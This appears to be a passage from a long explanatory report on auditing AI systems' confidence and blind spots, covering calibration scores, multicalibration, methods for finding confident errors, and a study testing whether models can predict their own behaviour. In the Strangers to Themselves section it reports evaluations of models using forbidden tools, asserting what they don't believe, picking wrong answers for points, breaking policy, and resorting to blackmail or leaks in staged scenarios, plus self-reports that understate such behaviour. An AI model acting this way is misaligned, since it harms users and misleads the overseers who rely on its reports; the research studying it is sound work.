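A data-processing mistake can also make a system look unable to judge its answers. The program that read the models' replies recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a number, which happened in 980 of 1,500 replies from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. The first version of the study treated these values as real and reported that the model's confidence varied widely but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.530. Cacioli withdrew this finding in the second version. On the 518 usable replies, the model's AUROC was 0.800, among the highest in the study.

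The default confidence values caused the false result. The model was right about 90% of the time whether or not the program found a number, so the default values gave no information about whether an answer was right. Only about 12% of the pairs of right and wrong answers contained two real confidence values. The other pairs were ties or favoured the right answer about as often as the wrong one, which pulled the score towards 0.5.

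Leaving out the missing values is better but also has risks. The program found no number in 59% to 74% of GPT-oss-120B's replies, depending on the subject group, so the usable replies aren't a random sample. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a case where averaging over differently worded prompts would silently exclude 20–25% of the confidence statements. A tester should report how many values are missing in each area. Otherwise, an area full of unreadable replies could look like one where the system can't judge itself, or could disappear from the results.

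### A different way of asking

The results also depend on how the tester asks models to express doubt. In a separate test, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) asked models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. A model that can recognise its errors should withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones.

Twenty models took both tests, and the rank correlation between their AUROCs on the two was 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers in the keep-or-withdraw test, which made its withdrawals nearly useless as flags, but its confidence percentages on MMLU separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.769. Google's Gemma 3 12B passed a check for usable signals in its decisions to withdraw, but its confidence percentages had an AUROC of 0.505, which is close to chance.

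The difference can't be blamed entirely on the form of the question, because the keep-or-withdraw test also used different material, including invented words and puzzles about what other people believe. Cacioli also later corrected an error in its scoring. A tester who wants to know whether users can rely on a system's hedges should still test the hedges themselves, on the kind of question those users ask.

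### Does the newer model doubt its errors, or make fewer?

When AUROC rises from one version of a model to the next, the newer version may have become better at assigning low confidence to its errors, or it may have stopped making the most confident ones. To tell these apart, Cacioli took the questions that the older version got wrong with at least 70% confidence and checked how the newer version handled them.

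| | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.708 to 0.798 | 0.565 to 0.771 |
| Older model's confident errors | 80 | 321 |
| Share the newer model got right | 35.0% | 82.6% |
| Change in confidence where still wrong | −7.9 points | −2.7 points |

The Gemma models improved mainly by making fewer errors. Gemma 4 corrected most of Gemma 3's confident errors, and the small drop in confidence on the rest could be due to chance. It also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 got right, with an average confidence of 90.8% in those answers. A user would get a warning about few of these new errors, despite Gemma 4's much higher AUROC.

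Opus 4.5 corrected far fewer errors but became clearly less confident in the ones that remained. Cacioli calls this a genuine gain in monitoring, and the later Opus 4.7 fits that description. Opus 4.7's average confidence was only 71.5% on the 31 questions that it got wrong and Opus 4.1 had got right.

The evidence for Opus 4.5 is less convincing because its confidence fell about as much on the questions it now got right (from 85.7% to 77.9%) as on those it still got wrong (from 89.1% to 81.2%). Within these 80 questions, it was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. It seems to have learned that the questions were hard, but not which of its answers were wrong. Some fall was also likely because the questions were chosen for the older model's high confidence, and extreme values tend to be less extreme when measured again. But that can't be the whole explanation,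 since confidence did not fall between Opus 4.5 and 4.7 on questions chosen in the same way.

### Multicalibration

An obvious remedy for averages that hide failing areas is to require good calibration in every area at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) called this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned with fairness in decisions such as lending, where a prediction might be accurate for a community as a whole but unfair to members who would repay a loan.

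Applied to an AI system's answers, the definition starts with a collection C of groups, which may overlap. Let accuracy(S, v) be the chance that an answer is right if it belongs to group S and has confidence v. The confidence is multicalibrated to within α if,

for every group S in C and every confidence level v: |accuracy(S, v) − v| ≤ α.

The full definition exempts up to a share α of each group, because some confidence levels contain very few answers. Ordinary calibration is the special case where C contains just one group with all the answers in it.

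A tester who has answers already marked right or wrong can use a simple procedure to bring the system's confidence into line with this definition. At each step, the tester finds the group and confidence level where the mismatch matters most, replaces the confidence there with the actual share of right answers, and repeats until no large mismatch remains. Each replacement lowers the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the square of the mismatch. In the earlier example, the first replacement changes 80% to 98% for capitals and the second changes 80% to 62% for citations. Each lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.18² = 0.0162, so together they reduce it from 0.160 to about 0.128.

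*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* applied this method to language models, and *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) extended it to longer texts. Both grouped material by features chosen in advance, but errors can still cancel out within such a group. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) give an example from the model Qwen3-8B in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. For answers about computer security with a confidence between 70% and 80% after correction by topic, average confidence (76.1%) was close to accuracy (74.7%). But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise. The sample is small, with about 34 answers in the first group, judging by the published percentages, and 53 in the second.

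Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. This lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with using topic groups alone. On three of the four, the reasoning groups alone did better than the topic groups alone. The model's reasoning therefore contained information about its errors that the question's topic did not.

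None of this improves the system's own flagging. A separate program produces the corrected number, and someone has to supply it with marked answers to questions like the ones users will ask, because a correction fitted to trivia questions may fail on political ones.

Multicalibration also doesn't guarantee good discrimination within a group, because every answer in it could carry the same confidence. Smaller groups would help, and if every answer formed its own group, confidence would have to match each answer's actual chance of being right. But smaller groups require more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of marked examples needed, which grows slowly as groups are added but quickly as they shrink, rising about 32-fold if the smallest group becomes a tenth of its former size.

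Multicalibration protects only the groups someone has specified, which is its most serious limit for finding unknown areas of ignorance. Fedorova and colleagues show that an answer outside every group can't receive a correction, however wrong its confidence is. Even an answer inside a group gets little protection if the group mixes different kinds of question. Suppose a tester sorts the questions in the invented four-area table into history, science and sport, but doesn't think to separate obscure details from the rest. A subject with the same mix of the two as the original table would have 84% accuracy. Correcting the confidence to 84% would satisfy the definition of multicalibration for that subject, but the confidence would still be 14 points too high for the obscure details and 11 points too low for the rest.

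## How can auditors find confident errors that nobody thought to test for?

Multicalibration can't protect groups that nobody has specified, so an auditor also needs ways to find those groups. Researchers first studied this problem in classifiers, which sort items such as web pages or photographs into categories and attach a confidence score. They call a classifier's confident errors "unknown unknowns" and its low-confidence errors "known unknowns".

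### Paying people to find confident errors

Random checks find few confident errors when such errors are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a program that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain any. If the program passes 5% of those pages as harmless, an auditor would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one such error. Checking the pages where the program is least confident turns up more errors, but its low confidence already flags those.

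The researchers instead paid people to look for pages that the program would get wrong. A worker entered a web address and immediately saw how the program classified it. If the worker thought the classification was wrong, they submitted the page, and trusted people checked it. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for a confirmed error, with larger bonuses for errors in which the program had been more confident.

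The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. With a flat bonus, workers mostly sent in harmless pages that the program had classed as hateful, because these were easier to find than hateful pages classed as harmless. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the program was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error and tied the bonus to the program's confidence.

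In the final version, 27% of submissions beat the hate-speech program and just over 25% beat a similar program for adult content. When checkers went through random samples spread evenly over the range of confidence, they found errors in 9% of pages for hate speech and 16% for adult content. This comparison favors the workers, who saw the program's classification before submitting and could drop any page it had classified correctly. The kind of error they found is better evidence for the method. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the program had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, while most errors in the random samples were borderline cases.

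The workers' finds also had something in common, since a new program trained on some of them classified the rest fairly well. But it did poorly on the errors from the random samples, which suggests that the two methods found different errors. A later paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, gives workers more guidance by showing them a simple rule that approximates how the model reaches its confident predictions, then challenging them to contradict it.

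### Searching groups of similar items

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) automates the search for confident errors and uses people only to check answers. In its example, a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats may learn to tell them apart by colour, and it will then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

Their method starts from items that the classifier has put in one category with confidence above a threshold, which they set at 0.65. It sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and describes each group by a short rule. It then has to decide which group to check next, with a limited number of checks. After one check in each group, it always picks the group with the highest value of

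average payoff + √(2 ln n / n_g),

where n is the total number of checks so far and n_g is the number in that group. The payoff is 1 for a confident error and 0 otherwise, leaving aside the cost of checking and an adjustment for groups that are running out of items. Suppose 100 checks have included 40 in one group, with 10 errors, and 5 in another, with none. The first group scores 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73 and the second 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the next check goes to the second group. The formula favours groups that have produced errors but keeps returning to those that have had few checks.

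On photographs of cats and dogs, this search did better than checking items at random or checking the least confident ones. It checked few white cats, which were in the training data, and many white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were not.

The method assumes that confident errors cluster together and that the available features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that if this were false, no search would beat checking at random. In three of their four data sets, they created the errors by removing whole subgroups from the training data, so some clustering was guaranteed. A language model's errors on facts that appeared only once in its training data may be harder to find this way, because the wording of a question doesn't show how often that data mentioned the answer.

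### Sorting test results into areas

Several current methods for language models start with the results of an existing test and look for areas where the model did badly. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a set of questions and a record of which ones the model got right. A language model briefly describes the ability each question needs, leaving out the question's specific content. A program then groups the descriptions into clusters and keeps splitting the clusters until every question stands alone. This produces a tree of abilities, and a language model summarizes each branch.

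The method works down from the top, testing whether accuracy in each branch is significantly below a threshold the auditor chooses. It reports a branch only if all its sizeable sub-branches are also below the threshold. Otherwise "algebra" might appear as a weakness when the model fails only at abstract algebra. The method produces a list of weaknesses described in words. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right when counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% when analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

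Zeng and colleagues checked their lists of weaknesses by measuring accuracy on separate questions that a language model had matched to each weakness. They also invented test results with known weaknesses to see whether the method recovered them. But the method runs many significance tests without correcting for their number, so some reported weaknesses may be due to chance.

EvalTree groups questions by what they seem to require, which may have little to do with where the model fails. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, use the results themselves to build the tree. A language model reads the questions and reference answers, but not the tested models' answers, and proposes several ways to divide them. The method keeps the division that best separates questions a model gets right from questions it gets wrong. For a single model, it measures this by

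gain = variance of the scores before the split − average variance within the new groups,

with each group weighted by its size. Suppose a model gets 80% of 100 questions right, a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A split into two halves with 96% and 64% accuracy lowers the average variance to about 0.134, a gain of 0.026. If both halves still had 80% accuracy, the gain would be zero. With several models, the measure also rewards splits that bring out differences between them.

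To check the results, they drew 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, built trees on half and tested the weak groups on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy in the weak groups fell below overall accuracy, averaged over five models from the published results.

| Benchmark | EvalTree | TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 14.4 | 24.8 |
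| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| BBQ (questions about social groups) | 1.6 | 14.8 |

TIDE found weaker groups on three of the benchmarks but did no better on MMLU-Pro, the one closest to a general test of knowledge. Its ranking of weak groups was fairly stable between the two halves, with correlations of 0.70 to 1.00.

Its finer comparisons need more caution because they may rest on very few questions. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on microeconomic market reasoning and GPT-5.4 scored 83.3%, while on contract law Claude scored 77.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%. A score of 83.3% could be five out of six, and 77.8% could be seven out of nine.

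### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) relies even less on what the questions are about. It starts with a table of which of 18 models passed each of 2,664 tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one frontier model failed and clustered them mainly by which models had failed them, giving the text a small weight. GPT-5.4 then labeled each cluster from five examples. Most clusters (86.7%) combined tasks from more than one benchmark. Some combined general knowledge questions with coding problems, which a tester dividing questions by subject would not group together.

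To check the clusters, Saban rebuilt them without one model, then used them to choose test tasks that would rank the clusters by how badly that model did on them. With 50 tasks, the rank correlation with the model's true order of weaknesses was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random tasks and 0.64 for tasks spread evenly over the benchmarks. With 100 tasks, using the clusters to choose tasks was no better than spreading them evenly.

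The clusters are less certain. More than half of the table's entries were missing, and Saban filled them with each model's average. The study reports choosing the text weight that best separated the clusters, but three of the other five weights did better on the published measure. Another 836 tasks count as universal failures, though the answer key may be wrong for some of them. The method also depends on other models' failures, so it may miss a gap that only the audited system has.

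### Looking inside the model for untested concepts

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) group questions by the model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or more. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as football news or legal terms, and a program labels each one.

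The method needs the benchmark questions, the model's scores on them, and an autoencoder. For each concept, it calculates the model's average score, giving more weight to questions where the concept is more active:

concept score = Σ (score on question × activity of concept) / Σ (activity of concept).

If a concept has an activity of 0.9 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.1 on one it gets right, the concept scores 0.1. The output is a list of concepts with low scores and another of concepts that the tests barely cover. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ten benchmarks missed 314 concepts entirely, including some about law and some about the AI's own instructions. The second list is especially useful to an auditor because it points to errors that reanalyzing the existing results could not reveal.

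Bohacek and colleagues checked the method by showing that it recovered weaknesses already described in the literature, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. This is good evidence that the method can find known weaknesses, but weaker evidence that its new finds are real. The method also can't detect a gap in a concept missing from the dictionary. To test a company's closed model, auditors would have to use an autoencoder made for another model, which the researchers found can give similar results.

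### Searching beyond an existing test

Other researchers collect new questions instead of sorting old ones. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on a graduate AI course for problems that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots had failed in October 2025. They received about 287 questions and kept 235 after reviewers removed those that were ambiguous, too hard for people or easy for models. Each question has a reference answer and a list of common mistakes, to which at least three annotators contributed. The researchers then tested 38 models and reported accuracy by type of task. No model got more than 60% right at counting objects in images.

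Asking a whole class produces more ideas than asking one tester, but the questions still reflect what the students thought to try. Trouble with counting, letters and clock faces was already well known. Because the reviewers removed anything too hard for people, the set can't reveal gaps in specialist knowledge.

An automated search can cover far more ground. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched 7.1 million Wikipedia pages for facts that a model gets wrong. The input is the collection of pages, access to the model and a budget. The search works as follows:

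1. Pick 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories, and have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions about each.
2. Put the questions to the model, and mark every paragraph where it gets more than half of them wrong.
3. Find the paragraphs most similar in meaning to the marked ones, and choose 40 of these at random for the next round.
4. Drop marked paragraphs that keep leading to easy ones, and repeat until the budget runs out.

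The method outputs a set of paragraphs on which the model does badly. A run of 20 rounds used 20,000 questions, which cost about $30 to write. The average error rate over eight models was 38%, against 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier method that builds hard tests from chosen topics. With random paragraphs in place of the similarity search, the error rate barely rose from round to round.

They also report 40.7 times as many errors as a method that invents tasks from a language model's own knowledge, though this compares failed tasks with marked paragraphs. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the source paragraphs and found no faulty answers. If the students were careful, fewer than about 0.3% of all the questions are likely to be faulty, not counting any mistakes in Wikipedia itself.

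The tested models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, but the procedure would work on newer ones. Its main weakness is that it searches near errors it has already found. If an area of ignorance resembles none of the paragraphs in the early rounds, the search may never reach it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting set affects the results.

### From a found error to an error rate

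The 38% is high because the search was designed to find errors, so it doesn't measure how often the models are wrong about Wikipedia. The share of submissions that beat a classifier has the same limitation, as does accuracy on Blind-Spots-Bench, whose reviewers removed the easy questions.

As in the comparison of 33 models, the worst of many small areas usually looks worse than it is, even in a random test. If a system gets 20% of questions wrong in every one of 40 areas and an auditor asks 25 questions in each, the worst area will typically have 9 or 10 errors (36% to 40%) by chance. The auditor should therefore write down a rule for what belongs to that area, draw new questions at random under that rule, and count errors and flags only on those. EvalTree and TIDE use held-out questions for this reason, but the resulting rates apply only to questions like those in the benchmark.

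*FactNet* (2026) reports a random test of this kind. The researchers drew 2,000 facts from a large multilingual database, split equally among dates, relations, quantities and places, and evenly across three groups of languages. GPT-4o, now an old model, declined 2.8% of the questions and got 34.1% of the others wrong. The error rate ranged from 22.4% in one language group to 44.1% in another, so the overall rate depends on giving the groups equal weight. Even if GPT-4o would have got every declined question wrong, it declined only about 8% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

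### Errors that already carry a flag

The two classifier methods search specifically for confident errors. The language model methods described above mostly use only whether an answer was right, so they may lead an auditor to areas that the system already flags well. In the invented example with four areas, 70% of answers about recent events are wrong, compared with 30% for details of familiar subjects, so a search for errors would put recent events first. But only 7% of answers about recent events are both wrong and unflagged, compared with 29% for familiar details.

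For the tree methods, the auditor can score an answer 0 if it is wrong and unflagged and 1 otherwise, then build the tree from these scores. In the Wikipedia search, the auditor would mark paragraphs that produce many confident errors, rather than many errors of any kind. Both changes help only if the system flags some answers and not others. If it states 100% confidence in nearly every answer, a search for confident errors will lead to the same areas as a search for all errors.

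Both searches still need ground truth. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of high-confidence errors, recommends using its diagnostics in audits with labelled answers and human review, and warns against treating the diagnostics as a guarantee of correctness.

### Areas that are hard to put into words

Many of these methods end with a description, usually written by a language model. Auditors may then keep the findings that are easy to describe and drop the rest, which would repeat the fault they are looking for in the system. TIDE runs this risk from the start because it can only choose among divisions that a language model has proposed. If the errors depend on how rarely the training text mentions a fact, dividing by topic or type of reasoning may not isolate them. FailureScope forms its clusters before labelling them, so a cluster can exist without a good label.

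A description can also be too vague for anyone to draw a fresh sample of questions from it. For example, Song and colleagues had a language model summarise the errors it was shown, and the summaries include "Inaccurate Interpretation of Patterns and Trends" and "Over-reliance on Assumptions and Generalizations".

An auditor can test a description of what the errors have in common by giving it to someone who hasn't seen them and asking that person to pick matching questions from a new set. If the system does no worse on those questions than on others, the description has missed the common feature. The auditor should still keep the original questions and write variants that change one feature at a time, to see which changes make the errors disappear.

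### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

After several searches, an auditor will want to know how many errors remain undiscovered. Software inspectors had the same question about defects and borrowed a method from ecology called capture-recapture. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. Inspectors replace the two catches with two independent searches for defects. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), a paper on undiscovered software defects, cites a review of ten years of research on the method.

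Suppose one search of an AI system finds 40 types of failure and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first search found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all types, its own 40 are 40% of the total, which is therefore about 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two searches found 58 different types between them, so about 42 remain unfound. This estimate is rough, because the estimated total would be 120 if the searches had 10 types in common and 80 if they had 15.

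It also assumes that finding a type in one search makes it no more or less likely to turn up in the other. If both searches are more likely to find failures that are easy to name, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Suppose there are 300 types, 60 easy to name and 240 hard. The first search finds 30 easy types and 10 hard ones, and the second finds 24 easy and 6 hard. By chance, they will have about 12 easy types in common and probably no hard ones. The auditor will again estimate a total of 100, a third of the true number. If the searches tend to find different types, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. This could happen with the paid workers and the random samples in *Beat the Machine*, which seem to have found largely different errors.

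An auditor who has run only one search can use the Good–Turing estimate of how likely the next error is to be of a new type. If 200 randomly drawn errors include 30 types that occur exactly once, that chance is about 30/200, or 15%. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how statisticians have used such counts to estimate the number of unseen animal species and of words Shakespeare knew but never used, and warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones. The estimate requires random draws, so it doesn't apply to errors from a search guided by earlier errors. It also varies greatly from sample to sample, as *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) notes.

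Both estimates depend on what counts as one type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the Good–Turing estimate to written criteria for judging text. When its program merged only criteria with closely matching words, nearly every one counted as a separate type, and the number of types seemed unlimited. Similarly, two auditors who describe the same failure in different words will miss an overlap and overestimate the total. They should agree on rules for merging types before comparing lists.

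Auditors can also estimate the number of easy and hard types separately, counting a type as easy to name if people or other AI systems list it without seeing any test results. In the example with 300 types, the estimate for the easy ones would be 30 × 24 / 12 = 60, which is correct. The hard ones would probably have no overlap, so the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

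## When a system describes its own weaknesses, is it describing itself?

An auditor could skip much of the search for a system's weaknesses by asking the system where it tends to go wrong. But an answer that matched the test results wouldn't be enough to show self-knowledge. AI systems tend to fail on the same things, so a good description of AI systems in general would match the results too.

The invented system with four areas shows that a match between estimated and true error rates can mean little. Suppose a tester asks it to estimate its error rates, and it answers 60% for recent events (the true rate is 70%), 20% for medical advice (5%), 10% for details of familiar subjects (30%) and 5% for everything else (5%). The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, r. It is 1 when the estimates rise in a straight line with the true rates, 0 when the two have no linear relation,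 and negative when the estimates fall as the true rates rise.

Despite the high correlation here (r = 0.88), the system ranked medical advice as riskier than details of familiar subjects, when the opposite is true, so an auditor who relied on its ranking would check the wrong area. Anyone who knew the usual warnings about chatbots could also have guessed the same four numbers.

A self-description is evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that it predicts the system's errors better than a generic baseline does.

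### Nine evaluations and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison on a large scale. They measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, asked the models to predict the results, and then asked for the same predictions about AI in general. The evaluations counted how often a model

- answered MMLU questions correctly, by subject (Capability)
- abandoned a right answer when the user insisted on another
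- chose an answer it believed wrong because that answer earned more points
- decided differently about people of different age, sex or race, for example on loans
- used a forbidden tool under pressure
- asserted something it did not believe under pressure
- broke an airline's booking policy for a persistent customer
- passed such a customer to a human agent
- resorted to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die in staged scenarios.

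Only Capability measures knowledge. The other eight concern conduct, where a model may have reasons to deny what it does.

The twelve models came from nine underlying models. Six were small or medium-sized, and the other three were frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted twice because it was run with and without step-by-step reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar divided every evaluation into conditions, such as the subjects of MMLU, and correlated each model's predicted rates with its measured rates across the conditions. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero.

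Measured rates contain chance variation, so even a perfect forecaster would fall short of r = 1. The researchers estimated how far short by simulating repeats of each measurement and correlating them with each other. That correlation is the measurement's reliability, and the highest r a forecaster can expect is

noise ceiling = √reliability.

With a reliability of 0.64, the highest attainable r is 0.8, so an observed r of 0.4 is half the maximum. The researchers dropped any combination of model and evaluation if its reliability was below 0.5 or the behaviour never varied. This removed 15 of the 108 combinations, nine of them because the model never showed the behaviour being measured.

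They also guarded against choosing flattering settings after seeing the results. They tuned the wording of the questions on one part of the data, wrote down thirteen predictions, and then scored the remaining data once. Nine predictions were correct, one was partly correct, and three were wrong.

### Taking the model out of the question

The table shows the average correlations, with Capability in a separate column. The two rows on measured results cover only eight evaluations because the researchers had not set aside any such results for the staged scenarios.

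| Who made the prediction | What they had to go on | Average r | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, about AI in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Other models, about themselves | Description of the situation | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured results on other conditions | 0.19 | 0.10 |
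| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, about AI in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Nobody (other models' measured results) | Other models' test results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

When models had only a description to go on, their predictions about themselves were almost unrelated to what they did. Showing them the exact questions (or, in the agentic evaluations, only the opening of a long interaction) raised the correlation to 0.24, typically about a quarter of the ceiling. Asking them the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28. The difference could easily be chance, so asking models about themselves had no measurable advantage.

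The 0.35 for other models' answers is less damaging than it looks because it comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels mistakes peculiar to one model. The average can do better than every individual model even if each has some private information.

A fairer test is to score each model's answers, one model at a time, against every model's results. The statistic is

self-advantage = average r with the model's own results − average r with other models' results.

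Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers fitted their own results only slightly better than other models' results (0.27 versus 0.25). If the answers described the model giving them, the gap should have been clearly larger. An auditor can run the same test on written lists of weaknesses by counting how many of the listed areas are among a model's worst, then repeating the count with the lists swapped between models.

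Models showed no advantage in reading their own records either. Given a model's results on some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, predicted the rest better than the model did. Claude may simply be a better analyst, so six models read each other's records as well as their own. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

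The wording of the questions may also explain the result. If the description of a situation addresses the reader as "you", a model may imagine its own response and report that, even when the final question is about AI in general. The researchers rewrote the descriptions without "you", leaving only the test items unchanged, and tested the six smaller models again. When the models were shown the exact questions, r was 0.37 for predictions about the model and 0.38 for predictions about AI in general.

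### Does the self-description add anything?

A self-description could do worse than a generic baseline overall and still contain something the baseline lacks. A partial correlation measures this. If s is the self-description, g the generic baseline and y the measured results, the correlation between s and y after allowing for g is

(r_sy − r_sg × r_gy) / √((1 − r_sg²)(1 − r_gy²)).

Suppose a self-description correlates 0.6 with a system's error rates, a generic baseline correlates 0.7 with them, and the two correlate 0.8 with each other. Controlling for the baseline, the partial correlation between the self-description and the error rates is 0.04/0.43, or about 0.09. The self-description therefore adds little to what the baseline already predicts.

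Blandfort and Pawar used other models' measured results as the baseline. Predictions from a description alone had a partial correlation of 0.04 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.14). Predictions from the exact questions added a little to the baseline, with a partial correlation of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of that gain came from the evaluations on demographic bias and on giving in to a user. Even this doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model might notice something about a question that matters for AI systems generally but didn't happen to show in the other models' results.

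Small tests make all these statistics unreliable for a single model. The airline evaluation's final test had only seven conditions, so a forecaster with no information would typically get an r of about 0.4, positive or negative. For the Capability test, with 23 subjects, the figure is about 0.2. Averages over many models and evaluations are steadier, though the models' results aren't independent.

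### What the Capability results mean

The Capability column is the most relevant to areas of ignorance. Its self-report correlation is 0.06, so when models were given only the subject, their self-reports barely predicted which subjects they would do worst in. Other models' measured results, which anyone could look up, predicted this with a correlation of 0.83.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the self-reports. Each subject had a fixed sample of 20 questions, so other models' results reflect how hard those particular questions were. A model given only the subject, such as chemistry, had no information about their difficulty, and a different sample of chemistry questions would probably lower the 0.83. It is fairer to compare the 0.83 with the 0.43 that models reached after seeing the questions, and that gap is still large.

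There was also very little about any single model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the reliable variation that is specific to one model as

1 − (r_pool / ceiling)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between its results and the average results of the other models. On Capability this share was about 0.04, which means that other models' results already reached about 98% of the ceiling. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own peculiarities could have added almost nothing. On the airline policy, the share was about 0.97, and the failure of self-reports there is much better evidence that models lack knowledge of themselves.

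The Capability test therefore shows that models' self-descriptions missed the gaps they share, but not that models are blind to their individual gaps. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave in general, but when asked about subjects of knowledge without seeing any questions, the models had hardly any such theory, and their predictions about AI in general reached only 0.10. Anyone relying on these self-descriptions is worse off than if the descriptions had been accurate but generic.

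Some of the failure comes from asking for percentages. When models only had to choose which of two subjects they would do better in, the correlation on Capability rose to 0.29. The published tables don't include results for the same choice about AI in general, so it is unclear whether any of that correlation reflects self-knowledge.

In another follow-up on Capability, six models predicted their own and each other's results, given only the model's name and the subject. They did about equally well for themselves (0.16) and for the others (0.15), and all five other models predicted Llama 3.3's weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did. When they could see the exact questions, their predictions about themselves fitted the results much better than their predictions about the others did (0.41 against 0.21). This gap may not show self-knowledge, because a model's predictions about the others also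 fitted its own results (0.28) better than they fitted the others' results. Reading a question seems to make a model partly work out its own answer, which affects its predictions about any model. The effect came from the data used for tuning, and in the final test the self-advantage on Capability was only 0.03.

The test also measured accuracy by whole subject. Two models with the same accuracy in chemistry may miss different facts, which subject averages would not show. A test of individual obscure facts might find more gaps that are specific to one model, and so give a better chance of detecting self-knowledge.

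### A favourable bias

Asking models about themselves did change their answers in one consistent way. In the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. When they could see the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than the outcomes they wrote down in advance.

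Explaining the measurement in more detail made some denials stronger. When asked in general terms, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose the answer with the most points 75% of the time. Its prediction fell to zero when the description made clear that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

On Capability, where a high rate is good, models predicted accuracy 7 points higher for themselves than for AI in general. When given only the subject, their predictions for themselves were 8 points below their actual accuracy, and their predictions for AI in general were 15 points below it. The predictions for themselves were therefore closer to the truth, so it would be a mistake to call them flattery. Once the models saw the questions, however, they overestimated their accuracy by 7 points.

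Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The true improvement could still be large enough to matter.

### Training a model on its own record

A model might describe itself better if its developers taught it how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by fine-tuning four models on records of how strongly each favoured the answer "yes" in different kinds of question. On 40 new categories of question, the correlation between predicted and actual tendency to favour "yes" rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

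But fine-tuning also changes how a model behaves, so a model can learn to accurately describe how it used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar think this partly happened to Llama, whose behaviour shifted most. However, their table, as labelled, shows that the tuned Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old (0.74), which suggests otherwise. Either way, a developer who trains a model to describe itself has to test it again afterwards.

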